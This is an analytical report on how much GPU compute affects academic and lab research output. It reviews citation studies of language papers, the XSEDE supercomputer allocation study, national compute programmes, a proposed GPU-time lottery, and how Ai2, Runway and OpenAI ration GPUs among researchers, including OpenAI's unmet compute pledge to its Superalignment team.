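Counts of accepted papers do not show a rapid increase in concentration. According to *From Replication to Redesign* (2025), ten institutions produced 27.0 percent of the top-tier papers at ICLR in 2023 and 26.7 percent in 2024. The leading universities have changed, however. Ling, in *‘Basically a Chinese racket’*, reports that Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Zhejiang and Peking universities took the top four places at ICLR in 2026. Tsinghua had 332 papers, about twice as many as Stanford. Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang were outside the top 50 in the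 2018 QS ranking, so a university did not need a high rank in 2018 to lead the field eight years later.

### Data that could settle the question

The most useful missing record is a yearly count of the GPUs available to each department's researchers, by type, from about 2010 onwards. Researchers could reconstruct part of it from purchase records, national computing allocations and the hardware that authors report in their papers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) analyses the hardware reported in papers on language. Researchers would also need each department's hiring history, to see whether its output rose when it got GPUs or when it hired someone trained in deep learning.

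Comparing topics within deep learning would help separate the effect of compute from that of skill. Proving theorems about neural networks takes expertise but few GPUs, while training large image models takes expertise and many GPUs. If lower-ranked universities kept up in theoretical work but fell behind in large-scale training, a shortage of compute would be the likelier cause. If they fell equally far behind in both, the cause would more likely be a shortage of people who understood deep learning.

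## Whether papers that use more GPUs have more impact

Many machine learning papers state which GPUs they used, so researchers can compare compute and impact paper by paper without guessing what hardware each university owns. Two large studies that did this both found that papers using more compute tend to receive more citations, but that compute accounts for very little of the variation in citations.

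The larger study is *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, by Shuai Chen and colleagues at Nanjing University of Science and Technology. It covers 13,921 papers from 2020 to 2025 in the main programmes of ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, three leading conferences on natural language processing. Chen's team used a language model to extract the type and number of GPUs from each paper. In a test on 400 human-labelled papers, the model correctly extracted both for about 89 percent of the entries.

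The team then calculated what they call GPU capability, the number of GPUs multiplied by each GPU's peak speed, for the largest setup in each paper. The median rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, which is the capability of four A100s. Newer GPUs and setups of three to eight GPUs account for most of the growth. Even in 2025, only 11.7 percent of the papers that reported how many GPUs they used had nine or more.

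### Which papers use the most GPUs

Capability was highest in papers on topics such as AI agents, models that write code, and language modelling, and lower in older topics such as grammar and sentiment analysis. Among papers from the same year, conference and topic, those with an industry author had 85 percent more capability. This difference is much smaller than the roughly hundredfold gap per researcher between OpenAI and a well-equipped university, probably because frontier labs seldom publish their largest projects at these conferences. Papers involving Chinese institutions were the most likely to be in the top fifth by capability for their year, at 30.4 percent.

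The other large study covers foundation model papers at eight conferences. In it, Hao and colleagues found no significant difference in GPU use between industry and academia. Only papers on pre-training used significantly more GPUs than others. But few of the papers reported how many GPUs they used, and a handful of very large projects made the numbers vary widely, so Hao and colleagues could easily have missed an 85 percent difference.

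### Citations and awards

From 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by GPU capability accounted for 84 to 90 percent of the total capability that Chen and colleagues recorded. These papers received 27 to 32 percent of the citations and 20 to 33 percent of the awards. About 14.5 percent of them were in the most cited tenth for their year and conference, compared with 9.1 percent of the other papers.

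A modest elasticity of citations with respect to capability would produce these shares, so they don't show that compute matters little. At the midpoint of each range, the average paper in the top fifth had about 27 times the capability of the average paper outside it and 1.7 times the citations, which implies an elasticity of log 1.7 ÷ log 27, or about 0.16.

Chen and colleagues also compared papers from the same year, conference and topic, adjusting for the number of authors and institutions. They used 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023, because later ones had had little time to collect citations. A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of 3.52 points in a paper's citation percentile among papers on the same topic from the same year, with a 95 percent range of 1.3 to 5.8.

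The table gives the results for other outcomes. An asterisk marks estimates that chance could explain. The last two columns come from a separate model that includes both the number of GPUs and their generation. "Newer GPUs" means Nvidia's A100 generation or later.

| Outcome | 10 times the capability | 10 times as many GPUs | Newer GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation percentile within topic and year | +3.5 points | +4.6 points | +4.2 points |
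| Citation percentile within field, from the OpenAlex database | +1.3 points* | +2.0 points* | +2.0 points* |
| Citations plus one (log regression) | +18.8% | +24.7% | +15.0% |
| Citations (Poisson regression) | +61.2% | +69.3% | +31.0% |
| Chance of being in the most cited tenth | +3.8 points | +4.4 points | +2.2 points* |
| Chance of an award | +0.9 points* | +1.3 points | −0.3 points* |

Impact, including awards, is more consistently linked to the number of GPUs than to how new they are. Only 111 of 5,357 papers won an award, so the team repeated the award analysis with a method designed for rare events. Papers that used ten times as many GPUs had 1.7 times the odds of winning an award, while newer GPUs again showed no clear link.

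The 4.2 points for newer GPUs are still surprisingly large, since an A100 is only about 2.5 times as fast as its predecessor, the V100. Newer GPUs also have more memory, which may allow different experiments. Or laboratories that get new GPUs early may be richer and better connected.

The authors' backgrounds explain only a little of the link between capability and citations. Among 2,077 papers with complete data, adjusting for the authors' earlier citations, publishing experience, institutional visibility and collaboration patterns lowered the estimate from 3.13 to 2.74 points. Also adjusting for whether the paper came with public code or data lowered it to 2.65. Engineering help, private data and publicity could account for some of the remaining link.

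### The citation elasticities

An 18.8 percent increase in citations for ten times the capability corresponds to an elasticity of log 1.188 ÷ log 10, or about 0.07. A 61.2 percent increase corresponds to about 0.21. Doubling a paper's citations would take more than 10,000 times the capability at the first value and about 28 times at the second. The 95 percent ranges, 0.03 to 0.12 and 0.13 to 0.28, do not overlap, so sampling error alone does not explain the difference.

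The two models give different estimates because they describe different averages. The log regression averages the logarithm of citations, so it mostly reflects the typical paper. The Poisson regression models average citations, which depend heavily on a few famous papers. In an invented example, ten papers written with few GPUs receive 10 citations each, while of ten papers written with ten times the capability, nine receive 10 citations and one receives 70. The average rises from 10 to 16, or 60 percent, but the average logarithm rises only as much as it would if every paper had gained about 20 percent. These figures are close to the two real estimates, which suggests that extra compute may be associated mainly with a better chance of writing a highly cited paper.

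Real citation counts are even more uneven than those in the example. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) tracked citations to 1,527 ICML 2023 submissions for 16 months. The median was 4 citations, the mean 14.7 and the maximum 979.

Statisticians disagree about which model to use. Thelwall and Wilson (2015), in *Regression for Citation Data*, tested several methods on simulated citations and recommended adding one to each count and taking the logarithm, which gives 0.07 here. But Silva and Tenreyro (2006), in *The log of gravity*, show that log regressions give biased elasticities when the spread of outcomes changes with the input, as it does in the example. According to *Logs with zeros?* (2022), researchers also should not read the log-plus-one result as an average percentage effect when some papers have no citations, because it depends on the units.

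The elasticity of 0.07 is probably the better guide for a student wondering whether more GPUs would help a typical paper. For a funder interested in the total citations of many papers, 0.21 is more useful because highly cited papers count towards that total. Both elasticities are per paper, so a group's total citations will rise by more if extra compute also lets it finish more papers.

The results also hold outside the main programmes. Among 1,620 papers from Findings, a second tier of accepted papers at the same conferences, the two elasticities are 0.09 and 0.17.

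### Foundation model papers

Hao and colleagues found that the median accepted paper used four GPUs. The mean was 46, because a few projects used thousands. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers, and the median project lasted about four months.

Hao and colleagues found that citations correlated only modestly with the number of GPUs, but more strongly with total throughput, which also reflects the speed of each GPU. This is compatible with the Nanjing results, because throughput includes the number of GPUs. However, Hao and colleagues did not adjust for topic, publication year or the authors' reputations, so their correlations are weaker evidence than the Nanjing regressions.

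Hao and colleagues also compared accepted and rejected papers at ICLR, the only one of the eight conferences that publishes its rejected submissions. On average, rejected papers used fewer GPUs and less throughput and had smaller teams, but the two distributions were very similar. The comparison included only about 600 rejected or withdrawn papers, and if these stated their GPUs as rarely as the other papers did, only about 100 gave a number. They also removed rejected papers that later appeared at another of the eight conferences. This took some of the better papers out of the rejected group, which could create a small gap even if compute had no effect on acceptance.

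Some of the study's main claims go beyond these results. Its introduction links GPU access to higher acceptance rates at all eight conferences, although only one of them provided rejected papers. Its conclusion states that projects with more GPU power produce better models and are therefore more likely to reach top venues, but the study did not measure model performance. The abstract reports that compute is correlated with national funding, but the results compare funding with GDP per capita and numbers of papers. The abstract also reports that compute is correlated with citations, while the project's web page, *Chasing Compute*, lists acceptance rates instead.

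The discussion section makes the opposite error by presenting the study as evidence that adding GPUs does not inherently lead to more impact, which an unadjusted correlation cannot establish either.

### Whether compute hardly matters

Adding GPU capability to the Nanjing model of citation percentiles raised R², the share of variation explained, by 0.0042, or less than half a percentage point. This is the strongest support for the view that compute hardly matters.

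But expert reviewers' scores for accepted papers, which ought to predict citations, do so about as poorly as GPU capability does. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) compared the scores of 414 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2014 with their citations seven years later and found a correlation of 0.05, or an R² of 0.003.

R² also depends on how much papers differ in compute. For a single added variable, the gain is

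gain in R² = b² × V ÷ W

where b is the effect of ten times the capability, V is the variance of the base-10 logarithm of capability that remains after the adjustments, and W is the variance of the outcome. With b at 0.0352 and W at 1/12, as for any percentile ranking, a gain of 0.0042 implies that V is about 0.28. Papers therefore typically differed from comparable ones by a factor of only about 3.4. If they had differed by a factor of 10, the same effect would have raised R² by 0.015.

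The size of the effect is a better test, and it is modest. In the ICML study, the papers that authors ranked highest among their own submissions received twice as many citations as those they ranked lowest, a larger difference than the 61 percent for ten times the capability. The choice of conference also appears to matter more. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, found that language papers at general machine learning conferences received about 75 percent more citations than matched papers at language conferences. On the same logarithmic scale, a paper would need more than 1,000 times the capability for an equal increase. Jurgens does not claim that the choice of conference causes the whole difference.

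The true effect of compute could still be larger than these estimates, because GPU capability is a poor measure of compute used. Eight GPUs might run for an hour or for three months. When Chen and colleagues checked 240 papers that reported GPUs, only 92 gave any information about running time, number of runs or similar quantities.

Missing data on how long GPUs ran lowers R², but it biases the elasticity only if running time is related to the number or speed of the GPUs. Suppose researchers with a tenth of the GPU capability run their GPUs three times as long. The real gap in compute is then only 3.3-fold, and the lower elasticity estimate rises from 0.07 to 0.14. If researchers with large clusters are the ones who run their GPUs three times as long, the estimate falls to 0.05.

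Authors also often report fewer GPUs than they used. Hao and colleagues compared the published number with the author's own account for 140 papers. The author had used more GPUs than the paper stated in 65 cases (46 percent), the same number in 54, and fewer in 21. Respondents explained that they had left some experiments out of the paper, or had used several clusters and reported only one. Random discrepancies make the elasticity look smaller than it is, though the estimate would not change if everyone understated their GPUs by the same factor.

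The language model used to find GPU counts also introduced errors. Among the 312 surveyed papers, it found a count in only 116, while human readers found one in 172. The share of papers that report a count is therefore probably higher than Hao and colleagues' figure of one in six.

Neither study's GPU figures include the GPUs that run models researchers use through an API. A project that relied entirely on a company's model may have needed a lot of compute without reporting any GPUs. Chen and colleagues left such papers out of their regressions instead of counting them as zero, but a team with one GPU and a large API bill still looks compute-poor. This is a smaller problem for their citation results, which end in 2023, than it would be for papers written now.

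The Nanjing data also omit some of the most compute-intensive language research, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla papers, which both appeared at NeurIPS. Jurgens found that general machine learning conferences accounted for about 4 percent of established language researchers' papers in 2015 and 31 percent in 2025. If the projects with the most compute and the most citations increasingly go to these conferences, the Nanjing data understate the link between compute and citations.

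Looking only at accepted papers can also hide a link between compute and citations. A paper that used few GPUs may have needed an unusually good idea to get in, while one that used many could rely partly on scale. Accepted papers would then have similar citation counts even if compute helped. Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern in reviewers' scores, which correlated with citations among papers that NeurIPS rejected but not among those it accepted.

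The largest gap in the evidence is that it leaves out projects nobody attempted. The CSET survey team told AIhub that academics adapt to the compute they have. A student with one GPU might study sentiment analysis because training code models takes more compute, and then write a well-cited paper. In the Nanjing data, that paper counts as a success with little compute. If more GPUs would have let the student move to a topic that attracts more citations, comparing papers only within the same topic misses that benefit. The elasticities of 0.07 and 0.21 therefore describe how citations vary with compute among projects that researchers already had enough compute to do, and they could be far too low for a researcher whose compute increases enough to change what they work on.

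## What happens when researchers are granted more compute

Compute grants give researchers more compute without changing their jobs, but most programmes favour applicants with stronger proposals, who would probably have published more anyway. The best evidence comes from XSEDE, a network of American supercomputers. Its managers cut awards when the machines were busy, so the cuts were largely unrelated to the quality of the projects.

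*Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) found that researchers who received more of the compute they needed published more papers and moved towards newer and less popular topics. The compute came from XSEDE, a supercomputing programme that the US National Science Foundation funded from 2009 to 2022. The most common fields in the study were materials research, biophysics and materials engineering, so its results apply only indirectly to machine learning.

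### How XSEDE divided its compute

Researchers at American institutions applied each quarter, with each lead researcher stating how much compute the project needed and supporting the figure with test runs. A committee of about 60 computational scientists then judged how much each project would need if there were no shortage. Reviewers learned how much compute was available, and how much others had requested, only after finishing their individual reviews. The committee accepted about 70 percent of proposals, and most of the rest succeeded in a later quarter.

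XSEDE's staff then compared the recommendations with the supply. They first moved projects from crowded machines to similar ones with spare time. If demand still exceeded supply, they cut every award with a formula:

award = (1 − G) × (Rₙ + F × Rₒ) × S

Rₙ is the part of the recommended compute that supports NSF-funded work, and Rₒ is the rest. F is a factor below 1 that gives NSF work priority, and S is a factor that cuts small awards less than large ones. G is the overall cut, which the staff set just high enough for the awards to fit within the machines' capacity.

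In an invented example, the committee recommends 10 million hours for a project, of which 6 million support NSF-funded work. F is 0.8, and S is 1 for simplicity. In a quiet quarter with G at 0.1, the project receives 8.3 million hours, or 83 percent of what it needs. In a busy quarter with G at 0.3, it receives 6.4 million, or 64 percent. The difference depends on how much other projects needed that quarter and is unrelated to this project's quality.

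### The comparison

Boudou and McKeon matched 711 grants from 2015 to 2022 to the papers that came out of them. The average grant received about 90 percent of the recommended compute. One in ten received 59 percent or less, and at least a quarter received everything. They then estimated

log(papers) = a + β × share + δ × log(recommended) + γ × NSF share + field and year effects

where the logarithms are natural and the share is the award divided by the recommendation. The recommended amount accounts for the size of the project, and the NSF share accounts for the priority in the formula. The field and year effects limit the comparison to grants in the same field that began in the same year. Only 523 grants had another grant to compare with in this way.

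If the shortfall was close to random, it should be unrelated to researchers' earlier success. Boudou and McKeon found no significant link between the share and a researcher's seniority, type of university, earlier papers or earlier citations. The share was also unrelated to how much researchers' requests exceeded what the committee thought they needed.

### How many more papers

Boudou and McKeon report that 10 percentage points more of the needed compute led to about 15 percent more papers. Their regression table implies an increase of about 9 percent, because the estimate of β is 0.902 and 10 points more therefore multiplies the number of papers by e^0.0902, or 1.094. The 15 percent appears to come from taking the effect of going from none of the needed compute to all of it, which is 146 percent, and dividing by ten. This overstates the effect of a small change because the model is exponential.

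The elasticity at a given share is the share times the change in log(papers) per unit of share. At the average award of 90 percent, the 15 percent figure gives 0.9 × log(1.15) ÷ 0.1, or about 1.3, which would mean doubling a project's compute more than doubles its papers. The coefficient gives 0.9 × 0.902, or about 0.8. Boudou and McKeon also estimated the elasticity directly and got 0.61, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.25 to 0.97.

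Whether the elasticity is 0.61 or 1.3 affects how a funder should divide a fixed amount of compute. Suppose it can support 100 projects in full or 125 equally good projects at 80 percent of what they need. The 125 projects would produce about 9 percent more papers than the 100 if the elasticity is 0.61, but about 6.5 percent fewer if it is 1.3. The corrected figures therefore support spreading compute over more projects, at least if the aim is to maximise the number of papers.

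### Why the elasticity may be so high

Even an elasticity of 0.61 is high. If it held over a wide range, ten times the compute would lead to about four times the papers. The citation elasticities for language research were 0.07 and 0.21, although those measure citations per paper rather than papers per project.

One reason may be that the cuts fell on compute the projects needed. Researchers requested an average of 61.5 million hours per grant, and the committee had already reduced this to 41.7 million before the staff made any cuts. If a simulation study can't complete its last few runs, the researchers may publish one fewer paper.

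XSEDE's users also had few alternatives. Some told Boudou and McKeon that typical university clusters were too small for their work, so a 20 percent cut at XSEDE was close to a 20 percent cut in all the compute they could use. Researchers who are denied funding can often find it elsewhere, which is probably why a study Boudou and McKeon cite found that grants from the US National Institutes of Health had only a small effect on publications.

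The estimate describes a project that gets more or less compute than it planned for, not one that plans to use more. In the same regression, δ is 0.28, so a project that needed twice as much compute and received the same share of it produced only about 21 percent more papers. This figure is not causal, because larger projects differ in many ways. But it suggests that a group that uses a larger budget to plan larger experiments could gain far fewer papers than an elasticity of 0.61 implies.

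The way Boudou and McKeon counted papers may also raise the estimate. They included papers that acknowledged XSEDE and papers that researchers reported to it. A researcher who received more time on XSEDE may have done more work there and less on other machines. The number of papers crediting XSEDE would then rise faster than the researcher's total output.

Renewals could bias the result in either direction. Awards lasted a year, and Boudou and McKeon combined each researcher's first award with any renewals. They argue that this makes their estimate too low, because the committee may have recommended more for groups that had already published, and larger recommendations took larger cuts. But new machines had nearly ended the shortage by 2022, so groups that kept renewing until then would have had both a higher average share and more years to publish. Controlling for total recommended compute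 removes some of this problem, but probably not all.

### Newer topics and fewer citations

Boudou and McKeon used a commercial database that extracts the main concepts from each paper's abstract. They measured how often other XSEDE researchers used the same concepts, when the concepts first appeared, and how many were new to the researcher. The table converts their coefficients into the change associated with 10 percentage points more of the needed compute. An asterisk marks estimates that are not significant at the 5 percent level.

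| Outcome | Average paper in the grant | Most extreme paper in the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Use of its concepts by other researchers | −6.5% | −16% (least studied) |
| Year its concepts first appeared | +0.1 years* | +0.4 years* (newest) |
| Share of concepts new to the researcher | +0.7 points* | +1.2 points (least familiar) |
| Number of concepts | +4% | +7% (broadest) |
| Citations, adjusted for field and year | −2%* | −6% (least cited) |

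The study's text gives a shift of 4 years for the newest paper, but the 4.2-year coefficient is for going from having none of the needed compute to having all of it.

Part of this pattern may simply reflect the larger number of papers. A grant that produces more papers is more likely to include an unusual one, so its newest paper will tend to be newer and its least cited paper less cited, even if compute has no effect on what researchers study. Larger projects also produce more papers, and they show this spread in both directions, with newer concepts in their newest papers and older concepts in their oldest. Judging by those projects, the extra papers alone would explain roughly 20 to 40 percent of the topic shifts in the right-hand column. They would not explain why the average paper also covered more topics and less popular ones.

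The fall in citations is significant only for the least cited paper. Boudou and McKeon found no significant change in journal quality and suggest that papers on unpopular topics have fewer potential readers. If their average estimates are right, total citations would still rise by about 7 percent, because the additional papers would outweigh the small fall in citations per paper.

These results support the idea that researchers with little compute choose safer projects. They fit less well with the view that scarcity makes researchers more inventive, although an unusual topic is not the same as an efficient method.

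### What XSEDE leaves open for machine learning

Machine learning may respond differently to changes in compute. Two of XSEDE's ten most used resources were listed as GPU systems, and they supplied only about 6 percent of the ten's compute. A materials scientist often knows in advance how many simulations a paper requires, but machine learning researchers can often test an idea on a smaller model. A cut in compute may therefore make their result less convincing without preventing the paper.

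The study includes only grants with at least one paper. Boudou and McKeon started with 1,063 grants, could not reliably identify the lead researcher for 112, and found no papers for another 230. A grant's chance of being in the sample was not significantly related to the share of compute, but the estimate is imprecise enough that a share 10 percentage points higher could have raised that chance by as much as 3 percentage points. They also had no record of abandoned projects, failed experiments or results that researchers never wrote up, so they could not tell whether cuts stopped work or only delayed it.

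The study also covers a narrow range of compute. Most grants covered between 59 and 100 percent of the compute needed, so the study is weak evidence about what would happen if an academic with four GPUs received 400.

A revised abstract on Boudou's *Working Papers* page reports the same pattern, including fewer citations, but gives no effect sizes. It now presents the study as a test of whether to concentrate scarce resources or spread them. According to Boudou (2026), the paper was still at the revise-and-resubmit stage at the journal *Organization Science* in June 2026.

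### Supercomputers on campus

Earlier research compared whole universities. Apon and Ngo (2014), in *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities on Academic Research Output*, measured departments' technical efficiency, or how close their output came to the maximum possible from the same inputs. Having a supercomputer on campus raised efficiency in chemistry, civil engineering, physics and history, but not in computer science, economics or English. HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015) reports that chemistry departments with a supercomputer were twice as efficient as those without one. In civil engineering the advantage was 35 percent.

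The computer science result is the most relevant one here, but it was published in 2014, when few computer scientists trained large neural networks. The paper also used the Top 500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, to identify well-equipped universities. *Application of the Cyberinfrastructure Production Function Model to R1 Institutions* (2025) cites later work that treats the list as an increasingly poor guide to a university's computing capacity.

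The benefits may not last without continued spending. In an earlier study by Apon and colleagues, universities that bought a supercomputer gained NSF funding and published more. University of Arkansas' *Supercomputers Increase Research Competitiveness* reports that both funding and publications fell after only two years at universities that did not keep investing. The benefits of a one-off grant for GPUs, which become outdated quickly, could fade in the same way.

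Wang, Huynh and Tang (*Powering Innovation*, 2026) used difference-in-differences to compare universities with and without a high-performance computing platform. Those with a platform became significantly more efficient at producing innovations. Part of the gain came from attracting and training leading researchers, so some of it may have come from losses at other universities. The effect was non-linear, so a single elasticity would probably describe it badly.

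### Cloud credits and direct allocations

A grant can give researchers time on a public machine, GPUs of their own, or credit to spend with a company. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) compared these forms of support in *Open Science, Closed Models*. They used language models to classify 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cited a foundation model, recording how the model was used and what support each paper acknowledged.

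Papers that acknowledged company credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely than comparable papers to use an open-weight model, and they tended to use larger models. They were no more likely to apply a model or to extend one (fine-tune it or build on it). Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or time on a shared supercomputer were 1.1 points more likely to extend a model and 1.1 points more likely to use open weights.

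Trišović and Sivaloganathan suggest that researchers can run any model on a donated GPU but can spend credits only on one company's platform. That explanation applies best to API credits, which pay for a particular company's models. Researchers can run open-weight models with general cloud credits, but the study put both kinds of credit in one category. Separate estimates would show whether cloud computing itself leads researchers to use closed models.

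The evidence on credits is also thin. Only 940 papers acknowledged them, and among papers whose authors' countries were known, the difference in open-weight use shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer significant. Researchers who already planned to use a closed model may also be more likely to apply for credits. The differences are therefore associations, and they concern the kind of research people do, not how much they produce.

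### What national programmes report

Most compute programmes publish counts of applications, awards and papers. These counts are evidence of demand and use, but measuring the effect of an award requires estimating what the same researchers would have done without it.

The clearest picture of demand comes from Canada's yearly competition for time on its shared research computers. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), which runs them, received 702 applications and granted 31 percent of the GPU time requested, compared with 84 percent of the time requested on ordinary processors. The GPU share had been 21 percent in 2024. Capacity tripled from one year to the next, but requests nearly doubled. At the Alliance's own cost rates, the GPU time it granted was worth about 16 million Canadian dollars, and meeting the remaining requests would have cost about 35 million more.

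The real shortage is probably smaller. The Alliance says most applicants request more GPU time than they need and leave some of it unused. It also lets researchers without an award run jobs when machines are free.

Comparing Canadian applicants who won GPU awards with those who didn't would not isolate the effect of compute, because awards depend on reviewers' scores, past use, research area and group size, all of which could affect output directly. XSEDE's committee also judged projects, but it recommended an allocation based on need, which was then cut by an amount that depended only on supply. Boudou and McKeon could therefore control for the recommendation and use the cut to estimate the effect of compute. Canada has no separate estimate of need followed by such a cut.

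Britain has gone further by estimating the economic return on ARCHER2, a national supercomputer that opened in 2021, mainly for scientific simulation. In *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2*, Herr (2025) counted more than 2,100 related publications with an average of 12.8 citations each. Herr also estimated that each pound of public money returned £8.30, with a 90 percent range of £4.60 to £24.10. A public funder of the machine commissioned the evaluation.

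That return comes from a model of what would have happened without ARCHER2, and 87 percent of the estimated benefit is the wider economic value of academic research, which Herr acknowledges is very uncertain. The evaluation also modelled what would have happened if Britain had kept its previous supercomputer, which is closer to the choice a government faces when deciding whether to upgrade. Compared with that scenario, ARCHER2 and the research on it cost an extra £294 million and brought an estimated £2.8 billion in extra benefits, but the benefit estimate depends on the same kind of assumptions.

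The US National AI Research Resource, a pilot since 2024, is more relevant to machine learning because it offers researchers both public computing time and company credits for AI work. Its supporters expect public compute to broaden participation in AI research without making scientists dependent on companies. Trišović and Sivaloganathan call this expectation contested and largely untested. Their results suggest that evaluators should report the two kinds of support separately, since researchers given credits may do different work from those given GPU time.

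### A lottery for GPU time

Allocating GPU time by lottery would settle much of this question without additional GPUs. Canada, for example, could randomly give half of the eligible projects 12 percent of the GPU time they requested and the other half 50 percent. If the two halves requested similar amounts, the total would be the same as in 2025, but the second group would have about four times as much compute relative to its request.

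Under the earlier sample-size assumptions, about 20 projects in each group would be enough to detect an elasticity of 0.61. If all 702 applicants took part, the lottery could detect an elasticity of about 0.15. Many applicants did not request GPUs, so reaching that precision would probably take several yearly competitions.

The organisers would have to draw lots within each field and project size, so that chance did not put most of the large projects in one group. They would also have to follow every applicant, including those who published nothing, and count all of each applicant's work, not only the papers that credited the programme. Records of the GPU time people used, including time from other sources, would show whether the group with smaller awards had made up the difference elsewhere.

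Such a lottery would still miss projects that researchers never propose because they expect too little compute. To include them, the organisers would have to draw lots before anyone wrote a proposal and tell each researcher how much GPU time to plan for. A third group could receive the cash value of the larger award. If its members spent the money on staff and produced more than the group given the larger GPU award, that would be strong evidence that people were the scarcer input.

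The closest plan so far is a field experiment on a marketplace for supercomputing access, which Boudou and McKeon are preparing with Kyle Myers. XSEDE's successor, ACCESS (2025), already has a suitable mechanism in a pilot that lets machine operators temporarily deduct less from researchers' allocations for the same amount of computing. If operators offered this lower rate to randomly chosen researchers, economists could compare those researchers' output with that of researchers charged the normal rate. The researchers who took up the offer would tend to be those with the most use for extra compute, so the measured return would probably be higher than for a typical group.

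## How frontier labs ration compute among researchers

Researchers at frontier labs also run short of compute, even though a researcher at OpenAI may have a hundred times as much as one at a well-equipped university. Executives, research managers and scheduling software determine which experiments go ahead, and several well-known researchers have left after such decisions went against them. These disputes are good evidence that researchers want more compute than they get, but much weaker evidence that more compute would greatly increase what a lab discovers.

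### Who decides

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in 2025 that the company's leadership splits compute between research and products, the heads of research divide the research share, and a small team moves GPUs between projects.

Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and that between reviews researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra GPUs for new projects. By early 2026, researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits" to start a project, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The American Bazaar.

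Google has to divide its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, between its researchers and its cloud customers. Cai (2026), in *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, reported for Reuters that this had caused tension between the cloud division and Google DeepMind. One of Cai's sources said that Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder with no executive title, had used his influence to push resources towards projects he favoured, especially AI that can improve itself.

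The split of GPUs between research and customers can also change during the day. Runway, a much smaller company that makes video-generation models, lends GPUs to its researchers when few customers are using them. Runway's *Borrowing the Night* explains that moving a machine from one use to the other takes 20 to 60 minutes, so the company divides the week into five types of period and plans the moves for each in advance.

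### Ai2's scheduler

Frontier labs have published little about their rules for sharing GPUs. The most detailed recent account, *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute rather than a frontier lab. Ai2's roughly 150 researchers share thousands of GPUs, an average of at least 13 each. At any moment, they request two to three times as many GPUs as Ai2 has.

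Under Ai2's old system, researchers set each job's priority. Each team could also protect jobs on a limited number of GPUs from preemption (stopping a running job to make room for another). Choosing high priority had no downside for researchers, so eventually only high-priority jobs ran. Some researchers kept GPUs occupied with jobs that did nothing, because a new debugging job took too long to start.

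Ai2 then gave important projects their own GPUs, but teams were ready to train at different times, so some GPUs sat idle while other teams waited. The new system instead gives each project a share of GPU time. In an example from Park's *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026), a Korean summary of Ai2's post, Program A receives 70 percent of a cluster and passes half of that to Project A1. A1 is entitled to 35 percent of the cluster, no matter how many other projects are waiting. On 1,000 GPUs, that would be 252,000 GPU-hours in a 30-day month.

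To keep to these shares, a scheduler has to track past use. Otherwise, as Nvidia explains in a post about its own software, one team can run job after job while another with the same entitlement waits indefinitely. Suppose A1 used 50,000 GPU-hours in the first ten days of the month, when its share for those days was 84,000. The scheduler would then run A1's next jobs before those from projects that had used more than their share.

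Finally, Ai2's system guarantees a minimum running time to jobs that draw on a project's budget, after which the scheduler may stop them. Jobs outside any budget have no such guarantee. A team that holds GPUs without using them now wastes its own budget.

Park gives the results of a 30-day trial.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time assigned to some job | 98% | 98% |
| Wait that one in ten debugging jobs exceeded | 2 hours | 30 seconds |
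| Promised GPU time that teams received | – | 98% overall, 90% for the worst-off of 15 allocations |
| Machine repairs that needed staff to step in | – | 74% fewer |

The shorter wait is probably the most valuable change for researchers, since someone who waits two hours for each attempt to fix a bug can make only about four attempts in a working day. Ai2 shortened the wait without buying any GPUs, so two labs with equal compute per researcher can differ in how much their researchers get done. Under the old system, the 98 percent in the first row included jobs that did nothing, so a busy cluster is poor evidence of useful work.

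The new system has drawbacks. It protects interactive sessions, in which a researcher works directly on a GPU, for at most eight hours, which researchers find less convenient. Large jobs can wait a long time because the free GPUs are scattered, a problem Ai2 was still investigating. Ai2 did not measure whether its researchers discovered more. Teams received almost all the GPU time they were promised because the promises add up to no more than the cluster can supply, so this does not show that they got all the time they wanted.

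At Runway, each team has a reserved GPU quota. Other teams can borrow its idle GPUs, but their jobs are preempted when the owner needs the GPUs back. Runway's *No Idle GPUs* reports that GPU utilisation rose by more than 20 percentage points.

### The 20 percent pledge

The best-documented dispute concerns OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems more intelligent than people. In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

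About six people familiar with the team told Kahn, who reported the story in Fortune, that the team never received anything close to 20 percent and that executives routinely turned down its requests for flex compute. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

One source said OpenAI never told the team whether its promise meant 20 percent of compute in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little in the first year without breaking its promise, but it disbanded the team before the larger amounts were due. The promise covered only compute secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total compute had tripled every year, that 20 percent would have been less than 1 percent of the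 total after three years.

Although the team missed its target, it may still have had as much compute per person as its colleagues. It had about 25 members at the end. If OpenAI had employed 500 researchers, the team would have been 5 percent of them, and any share of the compute above 5 percent would have given its members more than the average. Kahn's sources did not say what share the team received. The team published one set of experiments, in December 2023, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but according to one source, the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

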